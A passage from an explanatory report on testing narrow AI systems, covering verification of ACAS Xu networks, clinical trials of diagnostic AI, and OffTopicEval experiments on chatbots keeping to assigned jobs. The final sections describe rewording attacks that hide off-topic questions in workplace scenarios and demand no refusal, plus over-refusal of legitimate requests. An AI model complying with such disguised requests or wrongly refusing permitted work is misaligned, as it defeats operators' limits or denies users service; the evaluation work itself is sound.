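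An auditor who has the miss rate for each type can do this sum before the clinic buys anything. If the developer published only the overall 0.69%, the auditor can still set a ceiling. Call the old share of each type f, the new share g and the failure rate r. The new overall rate is the sum of g × r over all types, and multiplying and dividing each term by f leaves it unchanged:

new rate = sum of (g ÷ f) × f × r

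Let M be the largest of the ratios g ÷ f. Putting M in place of every ratio can only raise the total or leave it the same, and the remaining sum of f × r is the old rate. So:

new rate ≤ M × old rate

In the example, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.8, for clear scans and 0.20 ÷ 0.02, or 10, for poor ones. M is therefore 10, and the new clinic's miss rate can't exceed 6.9%. The actual rate, 2.4%, is well below that because most of the old misses were on clear scans, which are less common at the new clinic. But a second program that never missed on clear scans and missed 34.5% of the time on poor ones would also have had a miss rate of 0.69% in the test, and its rate at the new clinic would be 6.9%. An auditor who has only the overall score can't distinguish the two programs.

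The ceiling also determines how many cases a test needs for its result to hold after such a move. If M is 10 and the new clinic needs a failure rate below one in 1,000, the original test must establish a rate below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Collecting extra poor scans usually takes less work. A random sample of 2,995 scans would contain only about 60 poor ones, and if the program missed on six of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on poor scans would run from about 4% to 20%. The new clinic's overall rate could then range from just over 1% to about 4.5%. A few hundred more poor scans would narrow that range considerably.

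This assumes that the failure rate for each type stays the same, which depends on how carefully the auditor sorts the inputs. If "poor" meant slightly blurred at the first clinic and nearly black at the second, the 10% would not carry over. Narrower types reduce this problem but need more cases, so the auditor soon faces the coverage problem again.

For inputs missing from the test, f is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Suppose the new clinic also uses a handheld camera whose pictures were not in the test. The program might catch every diseased patient photographed with it, or none. The auditor can still bound the effect by counting those pictures. If they make up 3% of the scans, they can add at most three percentage points to the miss rate. A check that rejects unfamiliar pictures would also help, provided it recognises them. Even counting is difficult for the chatbot, because nobody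 has a list of the kinds of message it may receive.

Attackers make this worse because they choose their inputs. A jailbreak that appears in one in a million ordinary messages may appear in every message an attacker sends, so a ratio the clinic measured on its patients doesn't limit the attacker's success.

The ceiling also fails if the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose a health authority decides that clinics should refer patients with mild retinopathy, not just those with more advanced disease. The clinic sees the same photographs in the same proportions, so every ratio is 1 and the calculation still gives 0.69%. But the program still clears patients with mild disease, as its developers intended, and each of them now counts as a miss. Similarly, if the clinic changes its rules on who may book for a child, the chatbot may keep making bookings that the new rules forbid.

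The same inequality can help an auditor investigate a loss of accuracy that has already happened, by narrowing down the possible causes, each of which would need a different repair. For the glaucoma model described earlier, the miss rate was about 15 times as high among patients in the United Kingdom as among Chinese patients. If this wasn't due to chance, then some kind of eye or photograph was at least 15 times as common among the British cases as among the Chinese ones, the British images included kinds that the Chinese test lacked, or the two studies differed in which eyes they counted as referable.

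### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Testing a sample of inputs gives an upper limit on how often a system fails. In formal verification, engineers write down a property that the system should have for every input in a given range. A program called a verifier analyses all those inputs together and, unless it runs out of time, either proves that the property always holds or finds an input that breaks it.

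Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these prototype networks gave sensible advice.

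Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five options (carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

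Each network contains 300 simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the engineers knew which units did which, the rest would be linear equations that standard software can solve quickly. But 300 units with two states each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, also called Reluplex, that searches for an input that would break the property. It temporarily lets some units have inconsistent values, then corrects them, and considers a unit's two states separately only when the corrections keep failing. It often had to do this for only about a tenth of the units before the states of the others followed. If the search rules out every such input, the property holds.

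The verifier proved two properties, each for 42 networks. Under both properties, the networks never advise the aircraft to carry on in specified situations where the intruder is directly ahead. The proofs for one property took about eight hours in total. No finite number of test flights could have established either property for every combination of the five numbers.

The verifier proved a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. This discrepancy had also appeared in simulations, and the team said retraining would address it. Another property, which was stricter than the engineers needed, was false for 35 networks. The researchers decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The verifier used rounded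 arithmetic for speed, so the team could not fully guarantee that its proofs were sound.

None of these properties rules out a collision, because each concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds and what advice it gets next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft safely apart. They rounded positions, speeds and angles before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases manageable.

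Bak and Tran usually found a near-collision within a minute, and it also happened when they ran the original networks from the same starting point without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. They could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only at restricted speeds, such as between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision in the original version. These results show that engineers can prove sensible properties of a component and still have an unsafe system, though they don't show that a finished ACAS Xu would be unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

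Bak and Tran also compared their method with random simulation. For aircraft starting at different altitudes, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches contained none. An auditor who had only one of the batches with none could correctly have claimed, with 95% confidence, a near-collision rate below about two per million for that mix of encounters. But an unusual pair of speeds could still lead to a near-collision.

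Having only five inputs let the verifier finish, and because each input has a physical meaning, engineers could write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. A retinal program is just as narrow in purpose, but its input is thousands of pixels, and nobody can write "more than mild retinopathy" as a rule about their brightness. Image researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to the pixels of one picture can alter the answer. The original answer could still be wrong, and the proof doesn't extend to the next patient's picture.

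An annual competition gives some idea of how far verification has come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. The largest image network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and takes about 150,000 input values, though some of its problems involve changing only one pixel.

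Size is only part of the difficulty. The 2026 problems include two transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but researchers had reduced them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. In another set, researchers trained six image classifiers specifically to make robustness provable, then gave a leading verifier 60,000 problems about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to finish 2,994 problems, including 14% of those for one classifier. The classifiers were also provably robust on fewer pictures than they classified correctly. One was right on 83.5% of pictures but provably right under small changes on only 66%.

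Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 verifiers. The winner had one, and the program in fourth place had 94. A regulator who accepted a proof as evidence would need some assurance that the verifier behind it was reliable.

Two of the problem sets bear on the clinic's concerns. In one, the verifier must prove that a network reads a handwritten digit correctly however another program slants it, within limits. This proof covers a distribution shift, which is possible because someone described the shift in advance with a few numbers. The other set involves small networks that classify sentences, including medical queries, and might serve as filters for a larger language system. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a region around the numbers for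 several rewordings of that sentence. The clinic could use such a filter to catch messages about symptoms, but the proof would not cover the conversion into numbers, or a patient's description of chest pain if its numbers fell outside the region.

### Rare harms on familiar roads

Most systems are too large to verify, or do jobs that nobody can define precisely enough, so their developers have to rely on testing. If the harm is rare, testing takes a very long time, even for one narrow use. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how long for self-driving cars, using the same formula as for the chatbot, with miles in place of requests. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving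 day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars' death rate equaled the human one, they would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with 96 expected deaths, to estimate it to within 20%. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were better than human drivers. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles.

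Restricting the cars to one city in dry weather doesn't reduce the 275 million miles required, because the formula depends only on the confidence level and the target rate. If people on those streets die at half the national rate, the cars have to meet a stricter target and the distance doubles. A limited domain makes the test miles more like the miles the cars will drive later, and the company doesn't have to test them separately in snow. It also makes more common harms practical to test. For reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take the same hundred cars about two months. Real cars will be involved in some injuries, though, and estimating the injury rate to within 20% takes about 125 million miles.

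In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that this treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so he and his colleagues instead calculate how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. He agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

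Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this works for aircraft. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also examine the design and the reasons it should work until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. With that confidence, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without it, they give only even odds of another n. The initial evidence also has to cover only the first year, when few aircraft of the new type are flying, and those flights then provide evidence for the next year. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure may be enough.

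The saving depends on understanding why the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may not qualify, because their behaviour comes from training and engineers can't explain it in the same way. They would trust the learned part as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood software around it to block dangerous actions. The limit on the chatbot's calendar access is one such safeguard, and a narrow job makes it easy to build. The retinal program is harder to protect, because software would have to read the photograph itself to catch a missed case of retinopathy.

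## Clinical trials of AI systems built for one diagnosis

Evidence for a program like IDx-DR has to come from patients. In the strictest design, a prospective trial, researchers fix the software version, the measures and the pass marks before they enrol anyone. They also have to choose whether to measure the software's accuracy or its effect on patients' health. The choice matters because an accurate system can leave patients no better off.

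### What IDx-DR had to prove

The IDx-DR trial, which ran from January to July 2017, measured accuracy. IDx paid for it, so the design had to keep the company away from the results. A separate firm locked the software, held the images and results, and did all the maintenance until the data were final. The expert readers, clinic staff and statisticians didn't see the program's answers.

The pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity were less strict than they sound. Abràmoff and colleagues explain in their methods that the formal test was whether the results could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The team used the higher figures as targets when working out how many patients to enrol. The program's measured sensitivity of 87.2% exceeded the target, and its confidence interval, which started at 81.8%, excluded 75%. The program would have failed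 if the company had needed to rule out a sensitivity below 85%. If its true sensitivity were 87.2%, the trial would have needed about 2,000 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to give it an 80% chance of passing that stricter test.

The program gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients who had a complete expert reading, or 96.1%. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, but others needed up to five retries, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic that stopped after one attempt would get fewer results from the same software.

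The measured accuracy also depends on how the experts decided who had the disease. They worked mainly from photographs, but the patients also had a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the experts had found it in only six of them from the photographs. The program flagged 16 of the 19. When the team counted the scan findings as part of the correct answer, the program's sensitivity was 85.9%.

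None of this shows that the program saved anyone's sight, which would require flagged patients to see a specialist and get treatment in time. Abràmoff and colleagues hoped the program would help because fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. In a later randomised trial, ACCESS, an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. A higher completion rate is closer to a benefit for patients than accuracy is, but it doesn't measure their vision.

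### MASAI and the cancers that screening misses

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could safely reduce that to one radiologist for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

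The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read, and at the end of the reading they turned on the software's marks around suspicious areas. They made the final decision. The software rated 1.2% of the mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

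Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the results from two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
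| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers can also do harm, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused the woman problems, and treating them means surgery or drugs she didn't need. Hernström and colleagues point out that the extra cancers included no low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the usual worry. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly.

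Researchers also can't tell on the day whether a mammogram was read correctly. Every patient in the IDx-DR trial was supposed to have an expert reading, whereas in breast screening doctors investigate only the women they recall. If they miss a cancer in a woman they didn't recall, nobody knows until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it.

This is why the MASAI team chose interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. Some grow too fast to have shown on an earlier mammogram. But if AI support helps radiologists catch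 dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should appear between rounds, whereas finding more harmless cancers would not reduce that number.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, and about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, cancers that would never have caused harm, or a result of chance. Follow-up through the next round would help distinguish these explanations, because cancers found early in this round shouldn't turn up in the next.

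The more impressive-looking sensitivity figures mix the two effects. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93 with AI support, the 76 extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, even if all 76 cancers were harmless.

The team had also set a non-inferiority test for interval cancers, which AI support would pass if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went too far in reporting that AI had for the first time been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with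 breast cancer. In a passage that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes, Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study wasn't large enough to show superiority.

MASAI assigned women to screening with or without AI support at random, so the extra detections and the saved readings are very probably due to the AI support. The trial is good evidence that a screening programme like Sweden's can save nearly half of the readings without a large rise in missed cancers. Finding out whether fewer women die would take longer follow-up and probably many more participants.

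### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

In other trials the software worked as intended but brought patients no measurable benefit. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of these, LungIMPACT, which ran in five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The program, qXR, labels 29 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, so its scope is wider than that of IDx-DR. The trial tested it for a single use, moving abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue so that people with lung cancer would be diagnosed sooner.

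The hospitals turned this prioritisation on for some days and off for others, at random. Radiologists could see the program's markings every day, so only the order of the queue differed. The two main outcomes were the time from X-ray to a CT scan, which shows the chest in more detail, and the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. The team calculated that it would need 265 people with cancer in each group to detect a saving of ten days. It registered the trial publicly about four months before the first X-ray (ISRCTN, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time*, 2023).

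Radiologists reported faster on the days with prioritisation, with the median time to a report falling from 47 hours to 34. Across some 87,000 patients, that difference is far too large to be chance. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Many of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, so the team also looked only at scans within 14 days, and found a median of eight days in both groups. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis ran from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a saving of about a week is still possible, but the ten days the team had hoped for looks unlikely.

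The trial revealed this failure because of the outcome the team chose. If they had chosen reporting time, the trial would have been a success. Accuracy would have looked good too, since the program marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. The interim results might also have misled people. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported that, at that stage, patients had waited a median of 27 days for a CT scan with prioritisation and 32 without, a significant difference that had disappeared by the end of the trial.

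Woznitza attributes the result to delays after the report. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," he told UCLH (2026), the hospital group that led the trial. Reports came 13 hours sooner but still arrived after patients had gone home, and patients then had to hear the result, get a scan and see a specialist. NHS guidance prefers a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 172 scans in the trial met that standard. In an earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers read the X-rays immediately and sent patients for a scan that day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

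The result provides little evidence about whether the program helps radiologists find cancer, because radiologists had its markings in both groups. Of the 558 people with cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the program had marked but the radiologist had reported as normal. These 53 waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for people in whom both the program and the radiologist had found something. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if the radiologist had followed the program, but following it every time would also have sent many healthy people for scans.

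A narrow outcome also helps guard against results that look good only because of which patients were counted. In a trial that Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*, 205 British general practices either received stethoscopes with software to detect heart failure and two other heart conditions or carried on as usual. Practices with the stethoscope found no more heart failure than the others; their rate was 0.94 times as high (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, a summary of the trial. The manufacturer's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), led with the patients examined with the device, among whom doctors found 2.3 times as much heart failure. But doctors choose whom to examine, and they are likely to choose people who are breathless or have swollen ankles.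 They also used the device only 12,725 times in practices with about 700,000 patients, so even an excellent device could hardly have changed the total.

Other trials suggest that how clinics use the software matters as much as the software itself. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a program that searches medical records for signs of dementia. Used alone, the program did not lead to more diagnoses; 10.3% of patients received one, compared with 12.4% under usual care. When clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire, 15.4% received a diagnosis.

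AI can also reduce deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports on a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software analysed heart tracings and warned the responsible doctor about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The reduction was mostly among patients the software had rated as high risk, as would be expected if the warnings caused it.

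### Other clinics, other machines, later versions

A randomised trial shows what happened when particular people used a particular version of a system in a particular way. MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the switch to single reading together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that kept the software but showed radiologists the marks first would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

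The Swedish women may also differ from women elsewhere. Up to 35% of the invited population has an immigrant background, but the clinics did not record race or ethnicity, so the team could not check whether AI support worked equally well for every group. Swedish radiologists also recall few women, about 2% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues compare this with a Spanish study of a different AI procedure, in which the recall rate was 6.2% without AI and 6.6% with it. Where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, as is common in the United States, AI cannot reduce work by replacing a second reading.

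All the mammograms in MASAI came from one manufacturer's machines. Like the IDx-DR trial, which used a single camera, it therefore doesn't show how the software would perform on images from other equipment. A hospital could test that on stored images with known diagnoses, which is cheaper than another trial but measures only accuracy.

Only sixteen radiologists read the mammograms in MASAI, and eleven of them each read more than 5,000 a year. They had the experience to reject most of the extra-high-risk warnings, and less practised readers might have recalled many more healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women, when AI support had raised the detection rate from 5.1 to 6.1 per thousand, or about 20%. By the end of the trial the increase was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came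 to trust it more, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the change. More trust could eventually lower detection if radiologists look less carefully or lose some of their own skill, and a trial that enrolled women for 20 months may be too short to show that.

Better outcome measures also take longer to collect, and the software changes in the meantime. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results more than three years after the last woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It did no better on the cancers radiologists had missed, giving the top score to 44.5% of the women who went on to have an interval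 cancer, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

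## Experiments on whether a language model keeps to its assigned job

Both versions of Transpara could return only a risk score and marks on a mammogram, so the researchers running the Swedish trial didn't have to check whether the software would stay on task. The clinic's chatbot relies partly on written instructions to discuss only appointments, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models follow such instructions.

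### Twenty-one assistants with written rules

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for banking, one for travel bookings and one for medical scheduling. Each set of instructions listed what the assistant should do, what it must refuse, how to resist manipulation and what to reply when refusing. The team gave the instructions to 20 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and sent every assistant three kinds of request in English, Chinese and Hindi:

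- **In-scope requests:** 50 questions for each assistant, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked.
- **Plain out-of-scope requests:** 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to econometrics, the same for every assistant.
- **Reworded out-of-scope requests:** the same exam questions, which a language model rewrote for each assistant so that they looked like part of its job.

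The team told the rewriting model to hide each question in a long workplace scenario, present the possible answers as menu options or reason codes, and demand that the assistant not refuse. A confused patient wouldn't write like that, so the results for these requests reflect how the assistant handles attacks more than how it handles ordinary use.

Lei and colleagues found that three large models, Llama 3.3, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of plain out-of-scope requests and 82.96% of reworded ones. The second rate comes from the paper's detailed results. The paper also reports it as 70.72%, but that is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. Across the 12 models in the main comparison, the average failure rates were 30.3% for plain requests and 74.2% for reworded ones.

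The results in English for three open-weight models and six closed ones, which only their developers can run, were as follows:

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Reworded refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77% |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93% |
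| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07% |

To get the combined score for Qwen-3 235B, first average its two refusal rates:

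(99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01

Then take the harmonic mean of that figure and the acceptance rate:

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is, and an assistant that refused everything would score zero.

The score also gives plain and reworded requests equal weight, however often each occurs in actual use. Suppose the clinic's chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 concern appointments, 90 are plainly off topic and 10 are disguised attacks. At the rates in the table, Qwen-3 235B would wrongly refuse about 9 appointment requests and answer about 8 messages it should have refused. Mistral 24B, which has the higher score, would answer about 2 messages it should have refused, but it would wrongly refuse about 242 appointment requests. The clinic would probably prefer Qwen, unless a successful attack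 could do serious harm.

Among the closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three kinds of request, so a general-purpose model can follow narrow instructions under this test. But Lei and colleagues also found another rewording, which they don't disclose, that led both Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's job. A score of 97% therefore applies only to the kind of rewording the team used, and an attacker can try others.

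All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what a clinic would buy today. Written limits were also weak in tests of models that handle images as well as text. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports refusal rates near zero in some settings when instructions alone set the limit.

### How much depends on the details

A clinic can't predict its chatbot's behaviour from the name of the underlying model. Qwen-3 32B and Qwen-3 30B are similar in size and come from the same developer, but in the versions that reason at length before answering, the 32B model refused 4% of the reworded requests and the 30B model refused 93%. Llama 3.3 refused 69% of these requests as a human resources assistant but averaged 4% across all 21 assistants.

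The instructions also affect how often a model refuses out-of-scope requests. Lei and colleagues divided them into eight paragraphs and added one at a time. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of the plain out-of-scope requests with only the first paragraph, 85% with six, and 71% with all eight. So a supplier who adds a paragraph to fix one problem may make another worse.

Some models behaved very differently in English and Hindi. Mistral 24B accepted 73% of in-scope requests in English and 49% in Hindi, so it would have been much less useful to patients who wrote in Hindi. Qwen-3 235B accepted nearly all in-scope requests in both languages, but refused 62% of the reworded attacks in Hindi and only 29% in English.

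The team tried two fixes, each a few lines of text added after the user's message. In one, they told the model to forget the text above and concentrate on its original instructions. In the other, they asked it to restate the request in its shortest form before deciding whether to answer. The first instruction raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate on the reworded requests from 4% to 85%, while the model still accepted 98% of in-scope requests. Its combined score rose by 41 points.

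In other cases, the same reminder made models accept fewer in-scope requests. Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for these requests in English fell from 74% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused far more of the reworded requests than before, but its acceptance of in-scope requests fell from 97% to 57%, which lowered its score by 8 points. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted fewer than one in five in-scope requests. Restating the request raised GPT-5's score by 3 points, to 92%. A supplier could reasonably try either fix, but would have to retest in-scope requests in every language its patients use before keeping it.

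Many products also have a separate filter, which this experiment did not include. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes one used by the help desk of the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. A language model classifies each message as on or off topic before the system looks for an answer, and the assistant's instructions cover the messages that get through. The filter and the instructions together should catch more off-topic messages than either would alone, although a message worded to get around the instructions might also get past the filter.

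### Whether a harmless answer is a warning

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question, such as a banking assistant answering one about astronomy, has "fundamentally lost control". They treat such answers as a sign that its other safeguards may fail too, but they did not check whether the models that answered more exam questions also did more harmful things.

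One of their experiments gives the idea some support. After an assistant had answered one reworded request, the team sent it more out-of-scope requests in the same conversation. Llama 3.3, as the human resources assistant, had refused nearly all plain out-of-scope requests before the lapse but refused only 53% afterwards. Its refusal rate for reworded requests fell from 69% to 3%. Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B still refused plain requests about as often as before. The experiment shows that one lapse can lead to more of the same kind, but every request was a harmless exam question, so it doesn't show that an assistant would give out private data.

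Claude 3.5 Haiku's results don't fit the argument well. It refused only 8% of the plain out-of-scope requests, which on this view would make it the model with the least control. But it refused 78% of the reworded ones, even though they asked for the same information. The model may have treated a plain exam question as a harmless favour and an elaborate scenario with orders not to refuse as a trick. If so, an auditor can learn little from its off-topic answers about how it would handle a real attempt at manipulation.

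An off-topic answer is still evidence that the written limit failed on that message. How much the failure matters depends on the answer. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform meant to explain how the software works. If a user asks which treatment to choose and the assistant recommends one, the advice could breach regulations or professional rules even if it is medically correct.

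An auditor of the clinic's chatbot should therefore use few test cases about astronomy and many about symptoms, doses and test results. Patients are more likely to ask about these, and a plausible answer could do more harm. The exam questions in OffTopicEval included some on medicine, but a multiple-choice question about anatomy is a poor test of how the chatbot would respond to a worried parent.

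### Training the model to do less

A supplier can also try to narrow the model itself by training it to refuse everything outside its job. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this on models of seven or eight billion parameters, which were small for the time.

In one experiment, a model had to accept six kinds of task, including summarising text and judging whether a review was positive. The team trained it to refuse maths and programming requests, then tested it on those and on requests it had not been trained to refuse, such as general questions and recipes. All the methods also gave the model written instructions.

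| Method | In-scope refused | Maths and programming refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning on examples of refusals almost solved the problem for maths and programming but did worse than instructions alone on everything else. The model had learned to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples rather than everything outside its job. Yunis and colleagues found that more varied examples helped a great deal, and that fine-tuning then worked best. A clinic could collect many kinds of off-topic message but would never know whether it had enough.

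The two methods that did best on unfamiliar requests use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a message. Circuit Breakers trains the model so that this activity stays the same for in-scope requests but becomes very different for others, which prevents a sensible answer. A probe leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small classifier that uses this activity to accept or reject each request. Circuit Breakers was difficult to set up, and small changes in training could sharply alter its results. The probe rejected nearly a fifth of legitimate requests in this experiment, though only 4% in another.

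The team also measured how much each method changed the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed it only near the end of the prompt. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning leaves most of a general-purpose model intact. The model probably keeps the ability to answer requests outside its job, and clever wording may still get it to do so. Circuit Breakers changed the activity throughout the prompt and held up better against adversarial requests, which suggests that narrowing a model can do more than teach it to refuse.

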